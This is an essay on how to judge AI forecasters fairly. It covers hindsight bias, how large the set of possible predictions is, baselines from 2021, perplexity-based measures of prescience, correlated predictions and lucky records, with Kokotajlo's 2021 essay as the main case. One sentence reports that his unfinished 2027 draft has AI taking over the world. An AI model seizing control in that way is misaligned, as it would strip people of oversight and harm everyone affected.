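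But hindsight can also give a forecaster unearned credit, because readers who know the outcome can more easily find it in an ambiguous text. Fischhoff asked his students to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one version of the experiment, students who thought the British had won rated it 5.78 on average, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the warnings before the Pearl Harbor attack and wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear".

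Suppose an essay from 2015 discusses talking software, household robots and driverless lorries at equal length. A reader today will probably remember the part about talking software and may call the essay prophetic. In 2015 the same reader might have seen it as a list of possibilities.

These two effects need not cancel out, and hindsight probably tends to favour vague forecasters over precise ones. When a prediction is precise, readers know what the forecaster said and can only dispute how difficult it was, so hindsight mostly reduces her credit. They can also reinterpret a vague prediction to fit what happened, so hindsight may help the forecaster who made it.

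### Who came off better in the 2008 debate?

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether advanced AI would change the world suddenly or gradually. Yudkowsky thought that one small project might build an AI so good at research that it would soon outproduce everyone else. Hanson expected progress to be slower and more widely shared, and thought that computer emulations of human brains would probably come first. Yudkowsky has claimed that he came off better than Hanson. Readers who tested this claim in the discussion of *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* reached a mixed verdict.

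Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky on several points, including that Hanson had been unusually wrong about how soon AI would arrive. Hanson's timeline of about 300 years relied on asking researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability. Melanie Mitchell, for example, had estimated that work on reasoning by analogy had come 5 per cent of the way in 20 years. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten letter puzzles of the kind used in her research, and it got only one wrong.

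However, Christiano doubted that a small group could take over the world, and he also thought AI was taking longer to get from mediocre to excellent human performance than Yudkowsky's view implied. Kokotajlo at first defended Yudkowsky's claim because most people around him ten years earlier had expected AI much later or thought it unimportant. After reading Christiano's list, he agreed that Hanson did better on some points, and that people who had estimated AI's arrival from the computing power of brains had done much better than Yudkowsky. Beating Hanson is therefore weak evidence of skill, because other forecasts were available and some were better than either man's.

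The argument about small groups shows how hard it is to settle such questions afterwards, because nearly anyone can say that their view allowed for what happened. A reader called habryka thought that small teams could still lead the field, and recalled that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released its language model GPT-2. Christiano replied that GPT-2 was very far from taking over the world. Ten months later, Zack M. Davis counted 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka candidly accepted this as counterevidence and said he had become more doubtful of his view, but added that it had also predicted that huge teams would keep making contributions.

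Calling one view "less surprised" than another means that it gave the actual events a higher probability. This likelihood ratio is the right thing to compare, but neither side wrote down its probabilities, so a reader has to supply them after learning the outcome and also choose which events to consider. Fischhoff's experiments suggest that the reader's probabilities will be biased. When a forecaster has stated a probability for a defined event, the reader does not have to do either. Davis said that explaining why one's views are "less surprised" is not much harder than rationalising the views themselves. Jotto999 would have marked the debate "ambiguous", although he disagreed with Hanson on more points than with Yudkowsky.

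Even so, there are good reasons to ask the question. People seldom write formal forecasts about the issues that divide them most, and a clear mistake such as Hanson's about CYC, the hand-built database, should still count. Comparing two people may also be safer than judging one alone, because hindsight makes the outcome seem likelier on both views, so some of the bias should cancel out. A reader who prefers one side may still read that side more generously.

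The comparison works best when one person said something specific that turned out to be false, because the reader then has little to reconstruct. But this is more or less checking a stated forecast. For the rest of a debate, the fairest approach is to agree on the disputed points and how much each one counts before looking at what happened, and to include other people's forecasts from the same period.

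### Which remedies work?

Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, although it was larger in studies that tried to increase it. Their result combines different methods of reducing the bias, so one of them could still work even if the average does not. Roese and Vohs think that arguing for outcomes that did not happen works.

In one experiment, physicians read a patient's symptoms, considered several diagnoses and learned which was correct. Those who also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. A grader could likewise write down why chatbots might have stayed unpopular after 2021, perhaps because they remained too unreliable or too expensive to run. Two or three such reasons are enough. In other experiments, people who had to produce ten struggled, took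 this as a sign that the alternatives were implausible, and became more biased. An alternative can also increase the bias if it neatly explains the real outcome. For example, saying that an athlete would have won if she had trained harder may make her defeat seem more inevitable.

Relying on experts is not a proven way to limit hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among people familiar with the task. Guilbault and colleagues found no relation between expertise and bias, though according to Roese and Vohs they used a stricter definition of expertise. An AI researcher may know more about what people expected in 2021, but she also knows more explanations of what happened next.

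Graders should judge a forecaster's reasoning, and how difficult the prediction was, without knowing the outcome. A different person can check whether the prediction came true. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated a classic experiment with 692 people, where the original had 20. People rated the same decision more favourably when it had turned out well. This suggests that a forecaster's reasoning will also look better when the prediction comes true.

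Graders who don't know the outcome are easy to find for obscure predictions but not for famous ones, since almost everyone knows that chatbots became popular. A language model whose training data ended before the event could grade those instead, but someone would have to check that no later information had reached it. Telling a human grader to ignore the outcome does not work well, as Fischhoff's second experiment showed.

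Rating a prediction's difficulty before the outcome is known is the surest protection, because the outcome can't influence the rating. This is easy for forecasts that haven't been resolved yet. When a new scenario appears, several people can give each event a probability and store their answers with the text. The method can't be used for old predictions whose outcomes are already known. Spicer did not rate the difficulty of Kokotajlo's predictions about 2022 to 2024 until 2025, when he almost certainly knew how AI had developed.

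Another option is to mix real predictions with invented alternatives and ask graders to rate them all without saying which are real. This should make graders less likely to favour a prediction because of its author's reputation. It will not reduce hindsight bias much if they recognise the events that happened. Fischhoff's students saw all four possible outcomes side by side, and being told that one of them had happened still changed their estimates.

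Invented outcomes are probably more useful for testing whether a text is ambiguous. Following Fischhoff's design, a researcher could tell some readers the real outcome and others a false one, then ask each group whether the text had predicted the outcome they were given. If 70 per cent found the real outcome in the text and 60 per cent found the false one, the apparent hit would mostly come from the readers' interpretation. The events would have to be obscure enough for readers to believe the false outcome. Nobody seems to have tried this on AI forecasts, so the case for it rests on the logic of the original experiment.

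Documents from the time can correct false memories and are the best starting point for estimating how likely a hit was. But a reader who knows the outcome can easily pick out the documents that seem to foresee it. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make an existing order look inevitable by emphasizing the forces that triumphed and playing down the ones that were defeated. A fair search therefore needs a rule for choosing documents before anyone opens them, such as every article on language models in certain publications during the six months before the forecast. The reader should also go through each document in full, because hindsight makes failed expectations especially easy to skip.

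## How likely a hit was at the time

Documents from the time of a forecast can help a reader estimate how many developments the forecaster was choosing from. People in a technical field discuss far fewer developments than could conceivably happen. If they are discussing a dozen ideas and most will matter, someone who names several at random will seem to have foresight. Naming what would happen in AI over five years would be less remarkable in that case than if, as Alexander wrote when he introduced *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, the "sea of possibilities" is too vast for anyone to chart.

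The search space is the set of possible developments from which a forecaster in effect chooses. Suppose that eight new ideas in AI will succeed over the next five years, and that a guesser names six ideas at random. If she chooses from 20 candidates, 12 of them will fail, and there are 38,760 ways to choose six. To get exactly five hits she must pick five of the eight successes, which she can do in 56 ways, and one of the 12 failures. To get six hits she must pick six of the eight successes, which she can do in 28 ways. Her chance of at least five hits is therefore:

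*(56 × 12 + 28) ÷ 38,760 = 700 ÷ 38,760 ≈ 1.8 per cent*

If the field is discussing only 12 candidates, just four will fail, and there are 924 ways to choose six:

*(56 × 4 + 28) ÷ 924 = 252 ÷ 924 ≈ 27 per cent*

The record looks the same in both cases, but more than a quarter of guessers would achieve it from the shorter list. The chance changes quickly with the number of candidates:

| Candidate ideas, of which eight succeed | Chance of at least five hits in six random picks |
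|---|---|
| 40 | 0.05 per cent |
| 20 | 1.8 per cent |
| 16 | 5.9 per cent |
| 12 | 27 per cent |
| 10 | 67 per cent |

Nobody can count the candidates exactly. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo described one AI assistant that buys a USB stick and another that builds a professor's website, which a reader could count as two ideas or as one. Hindsight also tends to shorten the list, because people forget the ideas that came to nothing. Some ideas that were popular in 2021 did disappoint. Collier recalled that many of the bold predictions about AI at that time concerned misinformation and censorship, and Kokotajlo's own predictions on these subjects were among his clearest misses.

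The objection also depends on most of the ideas succeeding. If only five of the 12 had succeeded, the guesser's chance of naming all five would be under 1 per cent. The objection is therefore strongest when "success" is defined loosely, since almost any idea discussed in a field will matter to somebody.

### What a list of buzzwords leaves out

Someone who is guessing can list "chatbots, agents, chips, regulation" and commit to little. A forecast is harder to get right by luck if it specifies dates, quantities, the order of events and what will fail.

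Requiring dates makes a good record much harder to achieve by luck. Suppose the guesser with 12 candidates must also name the year in which each idea succeeds, and has an even chance of getting each year right. Her chance of getting at least five ideas right, along with their years, falls from 27 per cent to about 1 per cent. This calculation treats the dates as independent guesses, so it probably exaggerates the difficulty.

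A forecast that gets the idea right but the date wrong should get credit only for the idea. Kokotajlo's date for Diplomacy was three years off, while a random pick from the years 2022 to 2026 would have been off by two years on average.

How much a numerical prediction rules out depends on how close it must be to count as right. Kokotajlo wrote that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. If informed people's guesses about such a figure were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a thousandfold range, with the true figure near the middle, about 20 per cent of them would be within a factor of two of the truth. About 67 per cent would be within a factor of ten, so a hit under that looser standard would be no great achievement.

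A forecast's figures also have to be consistent with each other. Kokotajlo predicted that the largest models of 2023 would have about half a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and that nothing substantially bigger would appear in 2024. Yet in his section on 2025, he describes models as already having trillions. A grader who credits him for the larger figure should also check the smaller one.

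Predicting the order of events correctly can be less impressive than it looks. Kokotajlo's four stages (text prediction, chatbots, written reasoning and agents) can be arranged in 24 ways, but each stage builds on the one before, so an informed guesser would hardly have considered most of them. His prediction that developers would lose interest in making models bigger and start making them run longer is better evidence. In 2021 people could easily have expected models to keep growing, and extending that trend would not have led to his prediction.

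A forecaster who also has to predict failures can't get credit by naming everything. If eight of 12 candidates succeed, someone who lists all 12 as future successes is certain to get eight hits. If she has to say which four will fail, there are 495 possible answers and only one is right. Kokotajlo predicted many failures in his essay. He wrote that most apps built on language models would not yet work in 2023, that the hype would begin to fade in 2024, and that models writing notes to themselves would still end up producing gibberish.

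But some failures are easy to predict. Kokotajlo also wrote that AI would have no detectable effect on economic growth by 2026, and he compared it with the internet, which he said had not accelerated growth either. Most new technologies would have no detectable effect on growth after five years. Predicting a failure is better evidence of a forecaster's skill when informed people at the time expected a success.

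### Ruthenis's question to Kokotajlo

After *AI 2027* appeared, Thane Ruthenis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, reread Kokotajlo's 2021 essay to decide how far to trust the new scenario. He found the essay surprisingly prescient about failures as well as successes. For example, it described heavy investment in apps that did not quite work, and frightening demonstrations that people dismissed because AI systems would say all sorts of things. Kokotajlo wrote it when the leading language model was GPT-3, which developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. Ruthenis said he could not have come close to these predictions himself.

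*AI 2027*, by contrast, seemed ordinary to him, much like what well-informed people already expected. But he had barely known how modern AI worked in 2021, and he wondered whether the first essay would also have seemed ordinary if he had followed the field as closely then as he did in 2025.

Ruthenis asked Kokotajlo whether his advantage had come from making unusually good predictions, or from paying attention to the right things when almost nobody else did and then extrapolating in a fairly basic way. He compared this to beating a market. If the advantage came from early attention, it should be smaller now that many others are watching the same things.

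Kokotajlo replied that the essay had seemed less wild to insiders than to everyone else, since people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had found it about right. He guessed that two thirds of the difference Ruthenis noticed came from how much Ruthenis had learned since 2021, and the rest from *AI 2027* being more cautious, because it had several authors, more reviewers and less room for odd subplots. As for the two possible sources of his advantage, he thought early attention followed by basic extrapolation was the best way to make unusually good predictions.

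His recollection about insiders counts against him, which makes it more credible, but it doesn't prove that insiders would have made the same predictions. Finding a story plausible is much easier than writing it. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo quoted Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who wanted someone to describe the world in each year until AI became vastly more capable. Shlegeris said he did not know how to write even one plausible story of this kind, except for a ridiculously fast takeoff. So at least one well-informed person could not write the kind of story that other well-informed people later found about right.

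Readers can also agree with a story without noticing what it implies. In a later comment on his essay, Kokotajlo wrote that he thought many people who expected advanced AI to be more than 20 years away had found the story about right. But his own median date for advanced AI was about 2029 when he wrote it, and in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over the world. Those readers apparently did not see where the story was heading. If he is right about them, their approval shows that the story was plausible, but not that they had expected it.

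### When choosing the shortlist is the skill

Kokotajlo's reply to Ruthenis is persuasive because finding the right search space can be harder than choosing within it. Suppose a forecaster has to cut the 20 candidates to 12 without losing any of the eight future successes. A random cut would do this only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Someone who can do it reliably is skilled, even if she then names six of the 12 at random.

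How impressive her record looks depends on who else has the shortlist. She has a 27 per cent chance of at least five hits, about 15 times the chance of someone who picks from all 20. Getting that many raises the odds that she is skilled about 15-fold when she is compared with such people, but leaves the odds unchanged when she is compared with people who already have her shortlist. Her advantage can therefore disappear as others get the shortlist, even if her forecasting gets no worse.

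Kokotajlo's shortlist was partly his own and partly shared with others. He wrote the essay for a workshop on such stories while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that wanted to collect them. He took his trends in computing from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had used them to forecast the arrival of advanced AI. It seems fair to credit him with joining an unusually well-informed community early and doing more than most of its members to work out what its ideas implied. Neither achievement would give him much advantage over the many people who now follow the same trends.

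Some of the advantage may survive, because people can know about a trend and still refuse to believe where it leads. Kokotajlo told Collier that many economists reject growth above 10 per cent a year as unprecedented, although growth was once far slower than it is now. Being willing to follow a trend helps a forecaster only if the trend continues. He acknowledged to her that there are different lines to extrapolate, and that choosing between them takes reason and evidence.

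*China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues, 2026) analysed tens of millions of scientific articles published since 1990. It suggests that following trends well and departing from them well are different abilities. The paper distinguishes emergent work, which enters areas where ideas are already converging, from prescient work, which combines ideas in ways that look improbable at first and later become routine. Emergent work is somewhat predictable. When two concepts came close together on the study's map of science, the chance that new papers would combine them rose by more than 800 per cent.

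China's share of emergent work per paper rose from the lowest among the major producers to the highest between 2010 and 2020, while its rate of prescient work rose only modestly. The United States and Europe kept their lead in prescient work that crossed disciplines but lost ground in emerging areas. This country-level pattern is weak direct evidence about individual forecasters, but it is a reason not to assume that someone who is good at spotting where a field is heading will also foresee a change of direction.

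Early attention followed by basic extrapolation is closer to what Lockhart and colleagues call emergence. They do not treat it as a lesser talent, and say that recognising which emerging areas will matter takes sophisticated judgement. The essay would still have seemed prescient to most people in 2021, because they did not know that these ideas were converging.

### Finding a baseline from 2021

To decide how likely a hit was, a grader needs to estimate what an informed guesser would have predicted. Arb's five-point difficulty scale records an impression of this, but a grader can make a better estimate by looking for evidence from the time.

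Simple trends are the easiest source of a baseline. In October 2021, less than three months after Kokotajlo's essay, *forecasting progress in language models* fitted straight lines to results on public tests and extended them. The lines reached "human-level" performance within a decade. Anyone could have done this calculation, so a general claim that language models would improve quickly needed no special foresight. However, the author called the timeline surprisingly short, did not adopt it as a personal view and warned that the calculation might contain a mistake. An informed guesser would have known about the trend without fully trusting it, so treating its continuation as certain would set the baseline too high.

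Trends are most useful when the forecaster says how he departed from them. Kokotajlo wrote that training a giant model would cost a hundredth as much in 2025 as in 2020, and said he was basically using Cotra's forecast. But he expected costs to fall and algorithms to improve about 50 per cent faster in the near term than she did, and companies to be slightly less willing to spend. A grader can assume that the informed guesser had Cotra's forecast, and give Kokotajlo credit only where his changes brought it closer to what happened.

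Unlike trends, surveys and prediction platforms show how probable people thought an event was. But the grader has to use answers from when the forecast was made. An August 2021 essay's predictions of fast progress would look much more ordinary than they were if judged by Metaculus's estimate after the jumps of spring 2022. Surveys can also show which questions were difficult. In the survey that Epoch AI discussed, respondents did much worse on revenue than on software repair, so an accurate revenue forecast made at that time would deserve more credit.

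People who write survey questions can ask only about what they have thought of. In part of his essay, Kokotajlo predicted how chatbots would learn to talk about their own feelings and desires. He told Collier that nobody was asking that question at the time, and that he thought of it only because he was writing a story. He considers the prediction partly right and partly wrong. If he is right that nobody was asking, the absence of survey questions is some evidence that the prediction was original, but it is weak evidence because people may have thought of the subject and found it too hard to turn into a question.

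Kokotajlo proposed a different comparison, with other stories written at the time. In his introduction to *What 2026 looks like*, he expected events to diverge quickly from his story, and challenged anyone who held this against him to produce their own story from 2021. If it was equally detailed and more accurate, he would "bow deeply in respect". This is a fair reply to critics who claim they would have done better. But if nobody can produce such a story, that may be because hardly anyone tried to write one. Kokotajlo mentioned some stories by Christiano about how AI might go badly, but complained that they gave no dates, durations or numbers, so they can't be used to judge timing.

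A set of independent scenarios would be a much better baseline than a single rival scenario. Suppose 20 people at a workshop had each written a history of the next five years without seeing the others'. If 15 of them had included popular chatbots, that was an easy prediction. Models that run longer before answering would count as a hard one if only one person had included them. Organisers could easily collect such a set for forecasts made today.

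Comments from the time can give some evidence of how likely an old essay's claims seemed. Kokotajlo wrote that most Americans would get their news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts, commented that this was probably an exaggeration, because many people over 40 get their news from television, radio and print. Kokotajlo added her objection to the essay. An objection like this is good evidence that at least one informed person doubted a claim before its outcome was known. A lack of objections is much weaker evidence that nobody doubted it, because most readers don't comment on what they doubt.

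A grader can also search papers published before the forecast. When Collier asked whether anyone had been working on "bureaucracies", in which several AI systems check one another's work, Kokotajlo said he did not remember. Papers from before August 2021 could settle this more reliably. But finding an idea in one obscure paper shows only that it was available. Lockhart and colleagues counted a concept as emergent only if nearby concepts were converging on it, a fair number of papers already covered it, and that number was growing faster. A grader could use a similar rule to decide whether an informed guesser would have expected the idea to matter.

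Published papers may still understate what insiders knew, since companies do not publish everything and papers come out after the work is done. Much discussion of AI's future also took place on blogs and forums. Using several baselines and reporting the range is therefore safer than choosing one, because how much a hit proves depends heavily on how likely a guess was to be right.

### Measuring surprise with language models

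Researchers have tried to measure directly how surprising a text was when it appeared. In *A deep-learning model of prescient ideas* (2023), Paul Vicinanza, Amir Goldberg and Sameer Srivastava used BERT, a language model that predicts missing words from the words around them, to estimate how predictable sentences were at different times. They counted a sentence as prescient if it was hard to predict when it first appeared but easier to predict in later language.

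The usual measure of unpredictability is perplexity:

*perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each word)*

If the model gives each word in a sentence a 1 in 20 chance, the sentence's perplexity is 20. A sentence about chatbots would count as prescient if its perplexity were 80 under a model of 2021 language and 20 under a model of 2026 language, because other people would have started to write the same way. Gibberish might score 80 in both years, so it would be novel but not prescient. *To Discover Breakthrough Ideas, Look to the Outsiders* (Simmons, 2024) reports that Vicinanza used gibberish to explain why novelty isn't enough.

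The researchers applied the method to 5 million speeches in the United States Congress, 4.2 million court decisions and transcripts of 108,000 quarterly earnings calls. Prescient ideas came disproportionately from the edges of each field. They were eight times more likely to come from the smallest companies than from the largest, and highly prescient decisions were 22 times more likely to come from state appeals courts than from the Supreme Court. *A deep-learning model of prescient ideas* concludes that far-sightedness may depend on context as much as on the individual. If that is also true of AI forecasters, some of Kokotajlo's success may be due to his position in the field in 2021, and he could lose that advantage by moving to the centre.

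The method assumes that the model reflects what people could imagine at the time. Goldberg told Simmons that a statement the model rated as unlikely would have perplexed the speaker's peers. This is more plausible for a large profession than for a small group of insiders, whose conversations may make up little or none of the training text. A model of general language could have rated the 2021 essay as unlikely even if it seemed about right to people at OpenAI.

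Being early is also different from making a correct forecast. The model identified Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, as prescient because his fierce partisanship around 1990 resembled later politics, but he helped to set that tone. It also identified John Stennis, a senator who opposed the civil rights bills of the 1960s, because later campaigners against affirmative action echoed his arguments about limited government and individual freedom. Both men used language that became common, which they could have done without predicting anything. Similarly, "AI will replace most lawyers" and "AI will not replace most lawyers" could both become more predictable once people start arguing about lawyers and AI, though at most one can come true.

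Newer work uses models whose training data ended before the text appeared, so that they could not have memorised it. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, calculated the perplexity of more than 2 million research papers under five freely available models, using papers published just after each model's training data ended. Largely the same papers had high perplexity under each model. Replacing words with synonyms changed a paper's score by less than half a standard deviation, which suggests that the score reflects more than phrasing. Papers that a panel of 11 scientists nominated as surprising had higher perplexity on average than those rated unsurprising.

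But the most surprising papers were overrepresented among both the most celebrated work and the most discounted. A forecaster who makes startling predictions should likewise expect more spectacular hits and more embarrassing misses. Zhang and Evans also found that perplexity and reviewers' ratings rose together among about 8,000 conference papers, but for at least one model the correlation was only 0.03, so perplexity accounted for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in ratings. Such a measure can help find patterns in huge collections of papers, but it is little help in judging a single essay.

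For AI forecasts, it would be more useful to have a model estimate how probable each event was than to measure how unusual the wording is. The model must be trained only on text from before the forecast, so that its estimates don't reflect what happened. *PreScience* (2026), a test of how well AI can forecast research papers from earlier ones, requires the papers to be newer than the model's training data for this reason. The newest models therefore can't be used to grade an essay from August 2021. GPT-2, one of the models Zhang and Evans used, is too old because OpenAI released it in 2019. Its training data includes nothing from the two years before the essay, so it would probably rate 2021's common knowledge as unlikely.

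Some researchers are building models for earlier dates. The writer Gwern's *‘forecasting’ directory* lists a project by Göttlich and colleagues (2025) to train the largest possible language models on historical text. Such a model could serve as the informed guesser, but it might guess poorly. When *PreScience* used AI to simulate future research, the results were less diverse and less novel than the real papers. If a model's guesses are similarly narrow, it will give low probabilities to things that informed people were seriously considering, and forecasters will look more prescient than they were.

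A grader could test the model's calibration by asking it about many other possible developments from the same years, including ones that never happened. If events that it gives a 10 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time, its low estimate for a forecaster's hit is probably also too low. The test questions should come from documents written before the outcomes were known, because the developments people still remember are mostly ones that succeeded.

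## Luck, linked predictions and picking out the winners

Even when a grader knows how likely each correct prediction was at the time, multiplying those probabilities can badly understate how often a guesser would have done as well, because the predictions may be linked. If AI progresses faster than most people expect, nearly all the optimistic predictions tend to come true together.

Suppose someone makes ten optimistic claims. Each has an 80 per cent chance of coming true if progress is fast and a 20 per cent chance if it is slow, and the chance of fast progress is 30 per cent. Each claim then has a 38 per cent chance overall. If the ten results were independent, she would get at least eight right less than 1 per cent of the time. Because they all depend on the pace of progress, she gets at least eight right about 20 per cent of the time, simply by being optimistic when progress turns out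 to be fast.

### How much a linked set is worth

The effective number of predictions is how many independent predictions a linked set is worth as evidence. A simple formula estimates it:

*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Here *n* is the number of predictions and *r* is the average correlation between their results. A correlation of 0 means that one prediction's success says nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. In the example above, *r* is about 0.32. Spicer's table for Kokotajlo's 2021 essay has 35 predictions, and their effective number falls quickly as the assumed correlation rises:

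| Average correlation | Effective number of 35 predictions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35 |
| 0.05 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |

When predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, adding more of the same kind hardly helps, because together they can never count as more than about 3.3 independent predictions (1 ÷ 0.3).

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much a hit rate could move by luck. For independent predictions, the variance is inversely proportional to *n*. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r, and the effective number is how many independent predictions would have the same variance. Economists face a related problem when they average forecasts from people who make similar mistakes. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) fits a model with equally correlated errors to a survey of professional forecasters to see how soon adding forecasters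 stops improving the average.

The formula assumes that every prediction counts equally and that the results are equally variable, which for hits and misses means that the predictions had similar chances of coming true. It also requires a value for *r*, which nobody can measure directly for one set of predictions because history happened only once. A grader has to estimate *r* from similar predictions in other periods, or report the effective number for several plausible values of *r*.

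The formula also describes a simple hit rate, and a grader can sometimes learn more by counting linked predictions as one. Suppose 31 of the 35 predictions always succeed or fail together, and the other four are independent of them and of each other. The formula gives an effective number of only 1.3 because the large group dominates the hit rate. A grader who counts that group as one prediction has five independent results.

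Links between predictions also reduce the likelihood ratio. The record of three sharp hits in ten multiplied the odds of skill by about 240 when all the results were independent. If the three hits follow from one correct judgement about the pace of progress, they count as a single hit, and the multiplier falls to about 2.4 with the seven misses still independent.

### Optimists in a boom and sceptics in a lull

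A constant optimist predicts rapid progress whatever the evidence, and a constant sceptic denies the same claims. With the figures above, the optimist is right about 80 per cent of the time when progress is fast and the sceptic about 20 per cent. When progress is slow, these rates are reversed. A reader who first meets the two forecasters in a boom will probably think the optimist understands AI better.

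The ambition of the predictions also affects whether a period looks like a boom or a lull. AI improved quickly in 2025, but Jessica Taylor graded a list of predictions for that year and found that most overestimated progress. Someone who rejected every startling claim would have done well on her list without knowing much about the technology.

Predictions about relative rates better distinguish a forecaster's knowledge from general optimism or pessimism. If AI revenue and test scores both grow partly at a common pace, subtracting one growth rate from the other removes that common part. In the survey that Epoch AI discussed, for example, an optimist who raised every estimate would have improved on the respondents' revenue forecast but done worse on software repair, where their forecast was already slightly too high. Someone who raised only the revenue estimate would have shown some knowledge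 of how the two growth rates differed.

Predicted limits help in the same way, since a forecaster who expects rapid progress has to say what AI will still be unable to do. Predicted turning points are useful because they require her to depart from her usual view at a stated time, as Kokotajlo did when he predicted that developers would lose interest in making models bigger. But a sceptic who predicts a slowdown every year will eventually be right, so the grader must also count the years when no slowdown came.

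A forecaster can also do well for a long time by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Nuño Sempere imagines a world with a 2 per cent chance each year of a pandemic or another large catastrophe, so that one takes 50 years to arrive on average. Until it does, forecasters who correctly say 2 per cent have a worse record than those who say almost zero, and there is a 67 per cent chance that the first 20 years pass without a catastrophe.

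The Brier score, on which lower is better, barely rewards a forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 2% chance each year, even when it happens. She scores 0.96 that year, and someone who said zero scores 1. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, their totals over the fifty years are 0.98 and 1. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is better suited to rare disasters because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who gave zero probability to a disaster that then happened.

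Sempere suspects that many forecasters have adapted to a period of relative technological stagnation. Skilled short-term forecasters also disagree about AI. His own group, Samotsvety, expected more transformative change than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute chose for a survey on existential risk. Whichever group turns out to be right, some of its success could come from a general leaning its members brought to every question.

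### Finding the winner after the contest

In a passage from *Superforecasting* that Sempere quotes, Tetlock says "odd lucky hits" are inevitable when many forecasters make many forecasts. Suppose 200 people write about the future of AI, and each has a 2 per cent chance of a striking record by luck alone. On average, four will have one. If their results are independent, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one person will have such a record. If the writers all follow the same trends, the average is still four, but there may be none in most periods and dozens in a boom.

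A striking record is still some evidence of skill. If ten of the 200 are skilled, and each of the ten has a 20 per cent chance of a striking record, we should expect two skilled people and about four guessers to have one. The record raises the chance that its owner is skilled from one in 20 to about one in three. Readers who start with a figure higher than one in 20 because the person is famous count the same evidence twice, since the fame comes from the record.

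A forecaster's success is easier to judge when we know how many others failed. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems against each other and against human superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. By 11 August 2026 it had tested 527 forecasters. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of those with enough resolved market questions did worse than the market price they were given, so they would have done better by copying it. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found that none had beaten the price. Without that allowance, if all 527 had been exactly as good as the price, about 13 would still have appeared to beat it on a test that only one such forecaster in 40 passes by luck.

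Spectacular winnings call for the same caution. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. People heard about this return because it was so unusual, the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. Someone betting at fair odds has at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying their money that much, but if a million people tried, as many as 18 could succeed on average.

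To judge whether the profit was luck, it would be more useful to know the number of bets than the size of the winnings. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week. Luck would be a very poor explanation if the profit came from thousands of small bets on unrelated events, but a much better one if most of it came from a few large bets.

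### Why calling extreme events can signal poor judgement

In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini warned that the United States faced a housing bust and a severe recession. He was right, and became famous for it. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) points to several of his later failures. For example, Roubini predicted in March 2009 that the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would fall below 600 that year, but it ended the year above 1,115. Keohane was looking for failures, so these examples don't show how accurate Roubini was overall.

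Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, found that economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. They used forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 in a Wall Street Journal survey of about 50 economists, and called an outcome extreme if it was at least 20 per cent above or below the average prediction. The economist with the most correct extreme predictions, six, had the worst overall record. That economist's forecasts missed by 41.5 per cent, against an average of 17.4 per cent for the others, according to an interview with Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*.

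One of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, visited a jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He concluded that people had money to spend and raised his forecasts for 2005. He came first in the survey that year, but he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rankings.

The explanation, summarised in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a signal often do. Suppose ten of 100 outcomes are extreme. A bold forecaster predicts an extreme outcome 50 times, more or less at random, and is right five times. A careful forecaster predicts one four times and is right twice. The bold forecaster correctly predicts more extreme outcomes but makes 50 errors in total (45 false alarms and five misses), while the careful one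 makes ten (two false alarms and eight misses).

Denrell went too far in the interview by saying that successful bold predictions do not signal competence "at all" and that even two are more likely to be a fluke. Counting only the extreme hits is misleading because it leaves out the extreme calls that failed. In the example, half of the careful forecaster's extreme calls came true, compared with a tenth of the bold forecaster's, so a reader who knew about the failures could tell the two forecasters apart.

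Denrell made an exception for the statistician Nate Silver, who correctly predicted the result in all 50 states in the 2012 presidential election. He thought Silver had said much the same as others, but more precisely. Still, the 50 correct results count as far fewer than 50 independent predictions, because many states were never in doubt and polling errors often run in the same direction across the country.

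A hostile review on the investors' website Daily Speculations points out that the survey data cover only three years. It also gives a correlation of 0.53 between economists' success with extreme outcomes and their average error. The review objects that this is partly a result of how the measure works, because people who often depart from the average forecast will usually be further from the outcome. This is a fair objection to treating the correlation as a discovery about judgement, but it is close to Denrell and Fang's own explanation. According to the abstract of *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, they supported that explanation with a formal model and two laboratory experiments as well as the survey.

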